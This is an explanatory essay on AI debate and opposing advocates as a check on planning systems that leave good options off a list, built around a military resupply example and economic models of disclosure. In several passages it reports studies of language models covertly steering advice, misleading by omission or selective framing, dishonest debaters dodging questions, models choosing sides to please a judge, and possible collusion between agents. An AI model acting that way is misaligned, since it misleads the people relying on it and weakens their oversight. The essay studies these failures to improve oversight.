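# AI debate and opposing advocates as a check on one-sided lists of options

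## What one-sided option lists are and how opposing advocates might correct them

A one-sided option list gives someone a set of choices that favours one outcome through what it includes and leaves out. Every statement on the list can be true, but the person relying on it may still decide badly because a better option is missing. Human staffs have long produced such lists. AI systems now produce lists too, so quickly that users have little time to look for other options, and AI safety researchers have taken an interest in ways to check them. One proposal is to reward a second AI system for arguing against the first and have a person decide after hearing both.

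Military planning suits the study of this problem because it already separates the people who prepare choices from the person who makes them. Planners call a possible plan a course of action. The option set consists of the courses of action that reach the commander. An omitted alternative is a feasible course of action that is missing from the option set and that the commander might have preferred. The definition needs both conditions because every usable list leaves something out, and planners are right to drop impossible plans. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, includes among his criteria for good decision support that a tool should help people identify options and narrow them down to the realistic ones.

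### The resupply example

A commander must resupply an outpost. The planning system lists three options: a night convoy, an escorted convoy in daylight, and an air drop. It does not list a one-day truce with the armed groups around the outpost, during which ordinary trucks could drive in. The table gives the scores out of 100 that the commander would assign with full information, taking everything into account (lives, cargo, delay, political cost). The numbers are invented.

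| Course of action | Score with full information | On the list? |
|---|---|---|
| Night convoy | 50 | Yes |
| Escorted daylight convoy | 60 | Yes |
| Air drop | 55 | Yes |
| One-day local truce | 80 | No |

A commander who judges the three listed plans perfectly picks the daylight convoy and gets 60 points, 20 fewer than the unlisted truce would have earned. This can happen even if the planning system said nothing false and had no motive for omitting the truce.

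Ordinary gaps in data could produce the same list. In 2026, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published a case study of AI support for a very similar task, resupplying ammunition to US Army artillery and rocket units. It found that the main obstacle was access to data rather than software, because much of the data such a tool needs is held by individual units, in slides or in spreadsheets of their own design. A hint that local leaders would hold their fire for a day is even less likely to be in a database. Design can have the same effect, since a planning system whose developers described the world to it as vehicles, routes and aircraft will return plans made of those things. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, warn that political and ethical choices built into a system's architecture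 become invisible to the commanders who use it.

### One-sided presentation

A presentation is one-sided when its choice of options or facts favours one outcome, even if every statement in it is true. Leaving out an option is one way this happens. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), a taxonomy of deception by language models, separates three mechanisms: fabrication (asserting something false), omission (failing to provide relevant true information) and "pragmatic distortion" (misleading through framing or selective emphasis while saying only what is technically true). The taxonomy also allows for omissions and distortions that serve no goal of the system's. This fits the resupply case, where the commander loses 20 points whether the truce is left out by design or by accident.

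People produce one-sided lists of options even without AI. US Army doctrine has five tests for a course of action, which *Risk-Decision Methodology* (Brender, 2025) lists as suitability, feasibility, distinguishability, acceptability and completeness. Brender, a retired major who has taught the Army's planning process, writes that staffs are nonetheless used to producing one plan that the commander has already asked for, "with two throwaways", which leaves only one real choice. He defends the doctrinal practice of developing three full plans, partly because the two rejected ones can later serve as fallback plans or as deceptions the enemy will believe. But the five tests would not catch the missing truce. They only screen plans that somebody has drawn up and check whether those plans differ from one another, so a list of two convoys and an air drop could pass.

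*Advising or Convincing?* (2026) offers some direct evidence of slanted advice, reporting that language models covertly steer advice toward their own opinions. The researchers first made a model pick a side on a question. They then presented a user who leaned one way and wanted help thinking it through, and measured how far the answer moved with the user's position and how far with the model's own. The questions had two known sides, so the finding concerns slant in how models treat options already listed. It makes slanted option lists plausible but does not measure how often models leave out a good option. A model that simply adopts the user's view is no better for a commander, because one who already favors the night convoy would become more confident in it with nothing new to weigh against it.

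### AI tools that generate options for commanders

The planning system in the example is close to tools that armed forces have reported using or testing. In June 2026 the US Department of War launched Agent Network, a set of AI agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems. According to the department's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the agents turn what they find into "clearly presented options for commanders within seconds". The department says that Agent Network does not select or strike targets autonomously and that commanders stay in charge of every decision.

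Logistics planners use AI for the same purpose. General Randall Reed heads US Transportation Command, which moves troops and equipment for the other commands. In an interview for DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands generating war plans ‘faster and sooner’ with AI* (2026), he said AI lets his staff generate options for the head of US Strategic Command "faster and sooner". The US Army is at an earlier stage with COA-GPT, an experimental platform that generates and compares courses of action. The Army Research Laboratory's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) describes a July 2026 trial at Fort Irwin, California, and the aim of cutting planning from days or hours to seconds.

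A list of options can still be one-sided when a human makes the final decision. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo on military uses of AI, Rosen and Anderson-Samways object that these systems "structure the decision space before the human enters it". They add that a commander short of time will find it hard to verify the recommendations independently.

Published results show a good deal about the quality of the options on such lists but very little about what is missing from them. Henley (2026), in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports on DASH 3, a US Air Force experiment of September 2025 in which seven development teams worked with American, Canadian and British operators. The AI tools produced courses of action in under a minute, and 97% of the best tool's solutions were viable and tactically valid. People took around 19 minutes, and 48% of their options met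 that standard. Richards and Arrington (2026), in *The Machine Staff*, add that the vendor of the best tool had cleaned and translated the data before the software was given the problem, and that the trial was a two-week sprint. Even without those qualifications, a viability rate covers only the plans that a tool produced, so the list in the resupply example would score 100% because both convoys and the air drop are viable.

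Colonel John Ohlund, who led the Air Force team behind the experiment, argues in Henley's report that machines widen the choice and keep options open because they can explore many routes and combinations of supporting forces. That may well be right for variations on a known kind of plan, but a tool that compares two hundred convoy routes can still fail to suggest a truce. If a headquarters cuts its staff because it has such tools, it may lose the officer who would have suggested one. Richards and Arrington, who favour smaller staffs, warn that cutting too much human expertise and redundancy makes a headquarters less resilient.

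### Advocates, judges and debate

An advocate is a person or AI system that argues for one answer or option. The usual term in AI papers is "debater". The judge is the person or weaker AI model that hears the advocates and decides. In the resupply example, the commander is the judge.

In debate, two advocates argue against each other and a judge picks a winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed it in *AI safety via debate* as a way to train AI systems on questions too complicated for a person to judge directly. Two AI agents take turns making short statements, and each is rewarded only for winning.

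Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single advocate argues for one answer and the judge may question it. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, credit Michael and colleagues with introducing consultancy in 2023 as a baseline for debate. They observe that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in a situation much like consultancy. A commander with one planning system is in a similar position and can ask whether there are other ways to supply the outpost. A candid system might then mention the truce, but the commander has to think of asking, and the reply comes from the same system that left the truce out.

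Debate is a form of scalable oversight, a field that develops methods for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot check unaided. Rosen and Anderson-Samways recommend that the Pentagon invest in such methods for its decision-support tools. But *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds progress only in limited scenarios and no documented case of a leading AI company using these methods in production.

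### Three things an opponent can do

"Arguing against the planning system" can mean three quite different jobs, and most of the confusion about this remedy comes from running them together.

An opponent can refute a false statement. For example, if the planning system falsely reports that no escort is free before Friday, the opponent can produce a duty roster that shows one free tomorrow, so the daylight convoy is possible again.

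An opponent can add an unwelcome fact about a listed option. For example, if a planning system recommends a night convoy and gives the accurate reason that darkness will hide the trucks, but omits that the night route crosses a ford that floods after rain, the opponent can point out the ford.

Or an opponent can name an option that is not on the list. It tells the commander that a truce is possible.

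Irving and colleagues give a small example, about where to go on holiday, that includes all three jobs. One agent proposes Alaska, and the other answers with Bali, which nobody had mentioned. The first agent then raises an unwelcome fact, that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. The second rebuts this objection by pointing out that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The jobs follow one another so naturally in a debate that it is easy to miss how differently they deal with an omission.

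A little arithmetic separates them. Suppose that the one-sided account of the night convoy succeeds and the commander chooses it, for a true score of 50. The shortfall against the truce is 30 points, and it splits into two parts:

shortfall = (best feasible option − best listed option) + (best listed option − chosen option)

80 − 50 = (80 − 60) + (60 − 50)

The 10 points in the second bracket are lost because the commander misjudges the plans on the list. An opponent who refutes false statements and supplies missing facts can recover all 10 by moving the commander from the night convoy to the daylight one. The 20 points in the first bracket are lost because the list omits the truce. Somebody has to name the truce to recover them, since even a commander who knew every fact about the convoys and air drops could get at most 60 from this list.

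The boundary is a little softer in practice than in the formula. If the opponent mentions that market traders drive past the outpost unharmed every week, the commander might, with some luck, think of a truce unprompted. Naming the option is also not enough by itself. A commander who hears the word "truce" but doubts that the armed groups will keep to it may score the plan at 40 and send the daylight convoy anyway. The opponent then needs evidence, perhaps that the same groups kept a truce last spring, and the planning system may have honest objections of its own. So once the truce is on the list, it needs the same testing as every other option. Still, proof that an opponent is excellent at exposing falsehoods is not proof that it will propose plans of its own.

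### Three views of the remedy

Opinions divide on whether a second system would name the truce. One view, which rests on the argument of Irving and colleagues, is that a contest finds the missing option because an advocate who can name something better than the other side's proposal wins by naming it. Another view comes from economics, particularly Milgrom and Roberts's *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986). It holds that a contest brings the option out only if some adviser gains by revealing it, so two advisers who would both lose by a truce may criticize each other's convoy proposals without ever mentioning one. A third view, which draws on Miller and on Jiang, Chen and colleagues' *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), is that the commander is better served by a joint comparison, in which the advisers examine the options and the evidence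 together without trying to win.

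## The argument that a contest between two AI systems finds the best option

Irving and colleagues designed a game that gives each side an incentive to outdo the other's proposal. The rules of the game determine when the commander would hear about a truce that had been left off the list of options.

### The debate game

The simplest version runs in five steps:

1. Both agents see a question.
2. Each agent states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
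3. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and picks a winner.
5. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one agent's gain is exactly the other's loss, so each agent tries only to maximise its own chance of winning.

The judge follows plain instructions, for example to pick the agent who "said the most useful true thing".

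In training, developers would have a model debate a copy of itself many times and reward whichever side wins. After training, they could stop at step two, because a user needs only the opening answer. If training went well, the planning system would include the truce in its first answer, even without an opponent.

This depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in the debate game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, they hope that both agents will tell the truth as convincingly as they can in the game's equilibria (sets of strategies where neither agent gains by changing its strategy alone). The claim has some intuitive support, because someone defending a false account has to keep all of it consistent, while the opponent can win by exposing one flaw.

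Irving and colleagues regard the claim as an empirical one that may hold for some questions and judges and fail for others. Early trials with people were discouraging. *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes 2019 debates at OpenAI in which the dishonest debater often dodged questions about the weak part of their case. Dishonest debaters also tended to break a problem down misleadingly and then make claims that were individually true, which is very close to a one-sided presentation.

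### Alaska, Bali and the passport

Irving and colleagues' holiday example shows how a debate can be short and still deal with hidden flaws. An agent called Alice proposes Alaska, and another called Bob answers with Bali. The traveller, who is the judge, might favour Bali after these openings because it sounds warmer, Alaska after the passport objection, and Bali again after Bob's reply. The traveller could feel sure at each point, so the judge's confidence is a poor signal for when to stop. The debate ends when one agent resigns because it sees no further statement that would change the judge's mind.

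The agents follow one line of argument, each picking its strongest reply, and never list everything relevant to the choice, such as Bali's beaches or Alaska's mild summers. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go. An amateur cannot judge a professional's moves but can count the score at the end. A single game between strong players is also good evidence about the many games they did not play, because either player would have taken a better line if one existed.

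### Why two rounds are enough

A judge who can rank any two destinations needs only two rounds of perfect play to reach the best one. If Alice opens with anything less than the best, Bob can name something better and win. Alice can foresee this, so her only winning opening is the best destination.

The judge only has to compare two options, not search for them. A knockout tournament among 1,024 destinations would take ten rounds and 1,023 comparisons, but two perfect advocates reduce that to one comparison.

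The same reasoning works for the resupply example. Suppose that the commander, on hearing two options, always prefers the one with the higher score.

| First advocate opens with | Replies that win | Commander's score after a winning reply, or with no reply |
|---|---|---|
| Night convoy (50) | Air drop, daylight convoy, truce | 55, 60 or 80 |
| Air drop (55) | Daylight convoy, truce | 60 or 80 |
| Daylight convoy (60) | Truce | 80 |
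| One-day truce (80) | None | 80 |

The truce is the only option that no reply can defeat, so a perfect first advocate opens with it, and the commander gains the 20 points lost under the original list.

The table also shows that the first advocate has most of the incentive to name the truce, because the second only has to beat the opening. If the first opens with the night convoy, the second can win with the air drop, and the commander ends up with 55. This matters if the planning system never trained in debates and produces its usual list, because an opponent can then win with a slightly better version of the same kind of plan. When both advocates open simultaneously, they have an equal incentive to name the truce. It beats every other opening and draws with itself, so the only equilibrium is for both to name it.

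The argument assumes that the commander's rankings are consistent. If the commander preferred the truce to the convoy, the convoy to the air drop and the air drop to the truce, the second advocate could always win by replying with an option the commander prefers to the first. Some options may also be too different to rank. For example, a convoy that risks lives is hard to weigh against a truce that does political damage. In such cases, Irving and colleagues would let an agent argue that the question has no confident answer, and would have the judge reward that agent if the argument survives the other agent's attack.

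### Why an advocate cannot switch options later

Irving and colleagues also consider what should happen if Alice, after hearing "Bali", drops Alaska and proposes Hawaii. Hawaii is warm and an American needs no passport to go there, so it may well be the best of the three. Alice still loses under their rules, because Bali was a sufficient answer to Alaska and an agent who switches arguments admits defeat. They concede that this would be unnatural between people, who learn from each other as they talk, but they are interested in the equilibrium, where both agents already use the best arguments available.

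Holding advocates to their opening answers helped the honest side in the paper's one experiment. Two programs argued over which handwritten digit an image showed, revealing one pixel at a time to a judge that could not see the rest. Neither could lie about a pixel, but one had to defend a wrong digit. With four pixels, the honest program won 85.2% of the time if the liar had to name its digit in advance, but only 59.7% if any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the liar.

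But the rule also keeps any option missing from both openings out of the debate. This does no harm under perfect play, because a perfect advocate would have opened with the best option, but it can do harm when the advocates are weaker. Suppose the planning system opens with the night convoy, the opponent answers with the daylight convoy, and only then does the planning system come up with the truce. Naming it would lose the debate. The rule governs only who wins, so the commander could still order a truce after hearing of one, but a system that has learned to win will not mention it.

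How often this happens depends on how likely each advocate is to think of the truce in time. If each has a 30% chance and the two chances are independent, at least one opening will include the truce 51% of the time (1 − 0.7 × 0.7). If they always overlook the same things, the figure stays at 30%. Irving and colleagues recommend using the same model on both sides, because a much stronger advocate might tell lies that the weaker one cannot refute. Using the same model makes the advocates equally strong but also more likely to overlook the same options.

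### Free and assigned sides

In the original game, each agent chooses the answer it defends, and both may choose the same one. Irving and colleagues count this as a strength, because no agent is rewarded for fooling the judge. This freedom also lets an agent open with a truce, which an advocate assigned to defend the night convoy could not do even if it thought of one.

Most experiments assign the sides. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) moved partway towards free choice with a format they called open debate. One debater defended the answer the model would have given on its own, and the other had to defend the opposite answer. When the first debater's answer was wrong, judges noticed much more often than when a single consultant chose its own answer and faced no opponent. They did somewhat worse than with the consultant when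 the answer was right. Each question had only two possible answers, so no debater could propose a third. Kenton and colleagues left for future work a version in which both debaters choose freely.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) instead pairs a proposer with a critic, whose job is to object to the proposer's answer. In the resupply example, a good critic could talk the commander out of the night convoy, but its job would give it no reason to suggest the truce.

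### The PSPACE theorem

The two-round argument has a form common in logic, "there is an x such that, for every y". An option x is best if, for every option y, the judge does not prefer y to x. The first advocate proposes x, and the second looks for a y that the judge prefers to x.

Computer scientists classify problems partly by how many times such a pattern alternates between "there is" and "for every". To use this classification, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a fast algorithm, one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the question. What the algorithm can settle depends on how many statements it hears:

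- With no statements, it handles only problems that it can solve alone. This class is called P.
- With one statement, it can also settle problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, like a completed sudoku. This class is called NP.
- With two statements, it can settle questions of the form "is there an x such that, for every y, the judge accepts?"
- If longer questions may have longer debates, within reasonable limits, it can settle everything in a much larger class called PSPACE. These are the problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if it needs an enormous amount of time.

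According to the PSPACE theorem, every problem in PSPACE has a fast judge that will reach the right answer after a debate of manageable length if both sides play perfectly.

Counting prime numbers shows how this is possible. There are 25 primes up to 100, but suppose Alice claims 26. She has to say how many are in each half, and she claims 15 up to 50 and 11 above it. The 15 is correct, so Bob challenges the 11. Alice splits that range in half and claims 6 up to 75 and 5 above it, and Bob challenges the 5. After at most seven halvings, she is defending a claim about a single number, perhaps that 91 is prime, and the judge only has to notice that 91 is 7 times 13. For a range of a trillion numbers, about forty halvings would be enough. The judge never counts the primes, and Alice's best strategy is to give the right total at the start.

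The judge's task looks even easier in *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026). One advocate writes out a whole computation, the other points to a single step as wrong, and the judge checks only that step. For a circuit of about a million logic gates, the judge reads 23 bits. The proof assumes that both advocates have unlimited computing power and that one must argue for "yes" and the other for "no".

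Irving and colleagues call the comparison with complexity classes an analogy and do not expect practical AI systems to solve everything in PSPACE. Their theorem assumes a judge who never makes a mistake and agents that can compute anything. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) add in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that the agents may be unable to find a winning strategy even when one exists. They expect AI's advantage over people to come less from raw computation than from facts that people have not learned. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) recounts that later protocols dropped the assumption of unlimited computing power, but only for narrower classes of problems. The main obstacle was the obfuscated argument, a false argument whose flaw neither advocate can feasibly find.

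For missing options, the analogy is weakest at the words "for every y". In the theorem, y ranges over every possible statement, including the truce, whereas in a headquarters it covers only what the second advocate thinks of.

### True facts and a judge with limited patience

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, analyse a game they call feature debate, in which the advocates reveal only true facts and so can mislead the judge only by choosing which ones to reveal. The game models the world as a long list of features, and the question has a numerical answer between 0 and 1 that depends on some of them. Both advocates know every feature. Each states an answer, and then they take turns revealing one feature at a time. Lying about a feature would not help, because the opponent could point out the lie and the judge can check any one feature.

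The judge listens for N rounds, or 2N facts, and then makes the best estimate those facts allow, as if nobody had selected them. The advocate whose answer is closer to that estimate does better.

N rounds are enough if the answer depends on at most N features. Either advocate can then reveal all the relevant features without help, so the other gains nothing by withholding them. One willing advocate with enough rounds can therefore correct the other's one-sided presentation.

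If a question has even one more relevant feature than the debate has rounds, the judge's error can come close to the maximum. Suppose that a truce will hold only if all five armed groups near the outpost respect it. All five will, but the commander initially gives each group a 10% chance of doing so. With five rounds, the advocate for the truce can prove that every group will respect it. With four rounds, it can prove this for only four groups, while the opponent uses its own turns on true but irrelevant facts about trucks. The commander then gives a 10% chance to a truce that is certain to hold. The error approaches the maximum as the initial estimate for each group approaches zero. Advocates who foresee this outcome will both answer "10%" from the start, because the judge will reach that estimate.

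An opponent can also stall. It might reveal that insurgents mined the road last month, which forces the other side to use a turn showing that engineers have since cleared it. Each such exchange leaves the judge with less patience for the rest of the debate.

Debate works better if a few facts largely determine the answer. Kovařík and Carey consider a version in which each feature can affect the answer half as much as the one before, and each statement reveals one binary digit of a feature. After nine rounds, the error is at most an eighth of the answer's full range.

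The second speaker has an advantage in feature debates because it has heard everything the other side revealed and nobody answers its last statement. Kovařík and Carey suggest reversing the order as a test. If this changes the result a great deal, the debate is probably not tracking the truth.

Evidence on whether AI debaters gain an advantage by speaking last is mixed. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) ran debates on moral dilemmas and other subjective questions. When the debaters took turns, the AI judge favoured the second one far more than chance would explain in five of six pairings of models. Kenton and colleagues used questions with known answers and found no significant difference between alternating and simultaneous turns. An opponent that responds to a planning system would normally speak last,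 so any advantage from this would count against the planning system's proposal. Irving and colleagues suggest having the debaters make their statements simultaneously, or running two debates with the order reversed.

Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) argue in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a correct verdict in any debate does not determine which true claims the judge saw, how the advocates framed them or in what order the claims came.

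### What the argument assumes

The conclusion that a contest finds the best option depends on several conditions:

- The advocates may open with any option they like.
- They are good enough to think of the best option before the openings, or at least the first advocate is.
- The judge ranks any two options correctly after hearing the arguments. Irving and colleagues worry that people may simply believe whatever fits their existing views.
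- Refuting a lie is easier than telling one convincingly.
- The advocates want only to win. Advisers with preferences of their own may both prefer to keep an option hidden, and agents that can gain together may collude.
- Training reaches an equilibrium and stays near it. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which both agents become honest, forget how to expose lies, and then lose to an agent that starts lying again.
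- The debate is long enough to bring out the facts that matter, and neither side can win with an argument too complicated to refute.

Lechner and colleagues model agents that train on a series of verdicts from a judge without ever seeing the true answers. In some of their cases, a few wrong verdicts lead to several times as many wrong answers, even if the agents cooperate.

The judge's ranking also determines which option the contest rewards. If the commander would still score the truce at 40 after hearing every argument for it, two perfect advocates would both open with the daylight convoy, and neither would have reason to mention a truce. Some evidence suggests that AI models already adapt to the judge in this way. Carro and colleagues let models choose which side to defend after reading a description of a judge whose views conflicted with the models' own. The models often chose the side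 that suited the judge, and they switched far less without the description.

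## The argument that advisers reveal a missing option only if one of them gains by it

Debate training rewards an advocate for winning, so the advocate will name the truce if doing so wins the debate. Many of a commander's advisers instead have a stake in what the commander decides. Air transport planners, contractors and AI systems tuned to make good use of a vehicle fleet, for example, gain nothing by arguing well for a decision that goes against their interests. Economists have studied such advisers since about 1980, and their results are less encouraging than the debate argument about whether advisers will reveal missing options.

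### How a sceptical commander learns from silence

Much of this work assumes verifiable disclosure, which means that an adviser may withhold information but cannot lie, because the judge can check whatever the adviser says. Under this assumption, the judge can sometimes learn everything a single biased adviser knows.

Suppose a planning system's objective is to get the commander to choose the night convoy, and it has measured the ford on the route. The ford could be dry, ankle-deep, knee-deep or waist-deep, and shallower water makes the convoy look better.

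1. If the ford is dry, the planner reports it, because no other reading would help its case more.
2. A silent planner therefore does not have a dry ford. The best remaining case is ankle-deep water, so a planner with that reading reports it too, to avoid suspicion of something worse.
3. The same reasoning then applies to knee-deep water.
4. Only waist-deep water is left, so silence amounts to an admission.

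Economists call this process unravelling. The commander sets it off by treating every silence as the worst possible news, and needs no second adviser.

She does need to know several things, including which outcome the planner favours and that the planner has measured the ford at all. In *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026) let advisers be uninformed some of the time, with no way to prove it. She then can't tell whether a silent adviser knows nothing or is hiding something, so unravelling stops partway. Reporting also has to be free, since an adviser who must pay to disclose will withhold news that is only mildly good.

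Above all, the method works only if the commander has already thought of the ford, so it fails when the planner omits an alternative she has never considered. If she has never thought of a truce, she cannot notice that the planner is silent about truces. A general suspicion that something is missing helps her only slightly. If she assumes the worst about the ford, she knows to avoid the night route, but if she assumes that a better plan exists, she still does not know what it is. She could refuse to decide until the planner adds to the list, but no planner can prove that a list is complete, so her refusal would also punish honest planners and leave the outpost waiting for supplies.

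### When competition between advisers helps

Milgrom and Roberts examined the conventional wisdom that competition among interested parties brings out all the relevant information, provided that the information is verifiable. They found that it depends on the decision maker and on how the parties' interests relate:

- Competition may be unnecessary if the decision maker is strategically sophisticated and well informed about both the relevant variables and the parties' preferences. The commander who thinks to ask about the ford is in this position.
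- Competition is not generally sufficient if the decision maker is unsophisticated or not well informed.
- Competition can reduce or even eliminate the need for prior knowledge and sophistication if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. The same holds if the decision maker is trying to advance the parties' own welfare.
- In other settings, the decision maker needs both competition and a sophisticated scepticism.

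A commander who has never thought of a truce is not well informed in the relevant sense, so a second adviser reliably helps her only under the conditions in the third result. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) restates the central condition. Full revelation is the only equilibrium if, in every possible state of the world, some adviser wants that state known.

A simple case shows how the parties' welfare matters. If the commander scores each plan by adding up its value to her advisers, any plan that raises the total must be worth more to at least one adviser, who then has a reason to name it. But commanders do not usually choose resupply plans to please their planners, so in practice they have to rely on the advisers' opposing interests to bring out a missing option.

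### Two rivals who both keep quiet

Advisers can disagree without having opposed interests. Suppose the commander's convoy adviser does well when the commander uses the armed escort units, and her air adviser does well when she uses aircraft. Both know that a truce is possible, but it needs no escorts or aircraft, so neither would get any credit for it. The last column is for a different adviser, whose values are exactly the negatives of the convoy adviser's. The numbers are invented, and the commander's scores come from the original resupply example.

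| Decision | Commander's score | Convoy adviser | Air adviser | Exact opponent of the convoy adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escorted daylight convoy | 60 | 10 | 3 | −10 |
| Night convoy | 50 | 8 | 1 | −8 |
| Air drop | 55 | 2 | 10 | −2 |
| One-day truce | 80 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the commander considered only the three listed plans, she would choose the daylight convoy. The air adviser would then get 3, rather than the 10 it would get from an air drop, so it has a strong reason to tell her about ambushes on the road. The convoy adviser has an equally strong reason to tell her about anti-aircraft fire. Together, the two may tell her every relevant fact about the listed plans.

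Neither adviser will mention the truce, because it would leave both with nothing, while whichever listed plan the commander is leaning towards gives the convoy adviser at least 2 and the air adviser at least 1. Each has its own reason to keep quiet, so they need not conspire or even communicate. A commander who has watched them attack each other's plans may become more confident that she has heard every option.

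Adding more advisers who get no credit for a truce would not reveal that option. A river transport planner, for example, would only add boats to the list. An officer responsible for relations with the local population would name a truce immediately, because that officer would get credit for it.

### Exactly opposed advisers

The outcome changes if the exact opponent replaces the air adviser. The commander is again leaning towards the daylight convoy, which would make the opponent lose 10. The opponent would lose nothing from a truce, so it names the truce, even though it doesn't care about the outpost at all.

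The general proof takes one line. Write *d* for the decision that the commander would otherwise make, *t* for the best option, and *u* for the convoy adviser's values, so that its opponent's values are −*u*. If the commander switches from *d* to *t*, the gains are

convoy adviser: *u*(*t*) − *u*(*d*)  opponent: *u*(*d*) − *u*(*t*)

These add up to zero, so unless both are zero (a tie), one of them is positive and that adviser gains by naming *t*.

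Ties aside, the commander therefore cannot end up with anything worse than the best option in equilibrium, because one adviser could have done better by revealing it. The arithmetic works for any two options, but only the best one cannot be displaced once the commander has heard of it, as in the two-round debate.

Irving and colleagues designed their debate reward to be zero-sum, which creates this opposition between AI advocates. A headquarters cannot easily create it among human staff, whose careers depend on many things besides one decision.

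The guarantee also requires both advisers to know about the truce, because which one gains from it depends on the values and on the decision the commander is about to make. If only the convoy adviser has heard that the armed groups would hold their fire, it will keep the news to itself. If neither has heard, neither can reveal it, however opposed their interests are, and two AI models may well overlook the same options.

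The commander also has to be able to assess the truce once she hears of it because, as in a debate, nobody gains by naming an option that she will underrate. She may also be wrong about the plan she already favours. If she mistakenly values the daylight convoy at 85, the opponent has to correct that as well before a truce worth 80 can win.

Advisers' interests do not have to be exactly opposed for one of them to reveal a missing option. Suppose that the air adviser gets 4 from a truce instead of 0, perhaps because aircraft would patrol overhead. If the commander is leaning towards the daylight convoy, the air adviser now gains by naming the truce, since it would get 4 instead of 3. But if she is leaning towards the air drop, neither adviser mentions the truce, because the air adviser would get 10 from the air drop and the convoy adviser would get 2 from it and nothing from the truce. When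 advisers are only partly opposed, the commander may therefore hear of the truce only if she is leaning towards an option that the air adviser likes less.

### When competition reduces disclosure

Rivalry can even leave a decision maker knowing less than she would if her advisers cooperated. Gentzkow and Kamenica show this with an example of two drug companies. Each company's drug has a 20% chance of working well for a given patient. Half the patients always buy whichever drug looks better. The other half buy that drug only if it is more likely than not to work well for them. Each company decides whether to let patients find out how well its drug works for them.

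If neither company reveals its results, each sells to 25% of the patients, all of whom always buy. If only one reveals, its share falls to 20% and its rival's rises to 40%, because most patients learn that the drug they can assess does not suit them. If both reveal, each sells to 34%. Both would therefore sell more if both revealed, but each sells more by hiding its own results, whatever the other does. As a result, patients get no information when the companies compete, though a cartel would have revealed the results for both drugs.

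The problem goes away if each company can also publish results about its rival's drug, since each would gladly do so. Gentzkow and Kamenica generalise this into a condition called "Blackwell-connected". An information environment is Blackwell-connected if each sender, whatever the others do, can on its own bring about any feasible outcome that is more informative. They prove that competition never yields less information than collusion, whatever the senders' preferences, if and only if this condition holds.

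This is an argument against a headquarters giving the convoy adviser only road data and the air adviser only flight data. But even with all the data, neither adviser would reveal the truce. The theorem compares competition with collusion, and the two advisers would also hide the truce if they colluded.

Gentzkow and Kamenica (2016), in *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces*, get a stronger result by adding opposed interests. In their model, every sender can run any investigation it likes at no cost. If any subset of the senders is in a zero-sum contest, and the senders' payoffs are sufficiently nonlinear in the judge's belief, full revelation is the only equilibrium outcome. Two directly opposed advisers are then enough, even if the other advisers have different interests. The nonlinearity is needed because a sender whose payoff rises in a straight line with the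 judge's confidence gains nothing on average from an honest investigation, since the expected gains and losses cancel.

In both models, the senders choose their investigations simultaneously. Gentzkow and Kamenica warn that taking turns can change the result, because a sender may withhold information it wants revealed if revealing it would provoke others to reveal more. For example, the air adviser might withhold its evidence about ambushes if the convoy adviser would respond with evidence about anti-aircraft fire, since the commander could then lose confidence in both plans and ask about alternatives.

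Kartik and colleagues study advisers who cannot lie, who each hold different evidence, and who may face a penalty for disclosing or concealing it. Without a penalty, each adviser discloses the same evidence it would disclose alone. If there is a penalty for disclosure, adding an adviser makes the others disclose less.

An adviser may withhold evidence because it expects other advisers to present theirs. Suppose the convoy adviser has a moderately favourable report about the road, but presenting it could expose an informant. If it is the only adviser, it presents the report anyway, because the commander would take silence as bad news. If a second adviser is also presenting evidence, the convoy adviser expects that evidence to move the commander closer to the truth on average, and so to undo some of the damage from its silence. It therefore withholds the report to protect the informant. The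 commander can end up worse off than with one adviser, even if the second has the opposite bias.

Penalizing concealment has the opposite effect. Kartik and colleagues give the example of Honda, which US regulators fined $70 million in 2015 for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims. Under such penalties, each additional adviser makes the others more forthcoming, so the commander always benefits. A headquarters could try to create such a penalty by reviewing old decisions for options that its advisers knew about and left out, but this would work only for omissions the review could detect.

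### Why paid partisans search harder

The advisers discussed so far either already know about the truce or can investigate it without effort. In practice, finding out whether the armed groups would agree to a truce takes effort. Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole's "Advocates" (1999) addresses this problem. As Gentzkow and Kamenica summarise it, an employer hires agents to gather information that takes effort to obtain, cannot see how hard they work, and can make their pay depend only on the final decision. Under these conditions, two advocates with opposed interests either produce more information than one unbiased agent or cost the employer less.

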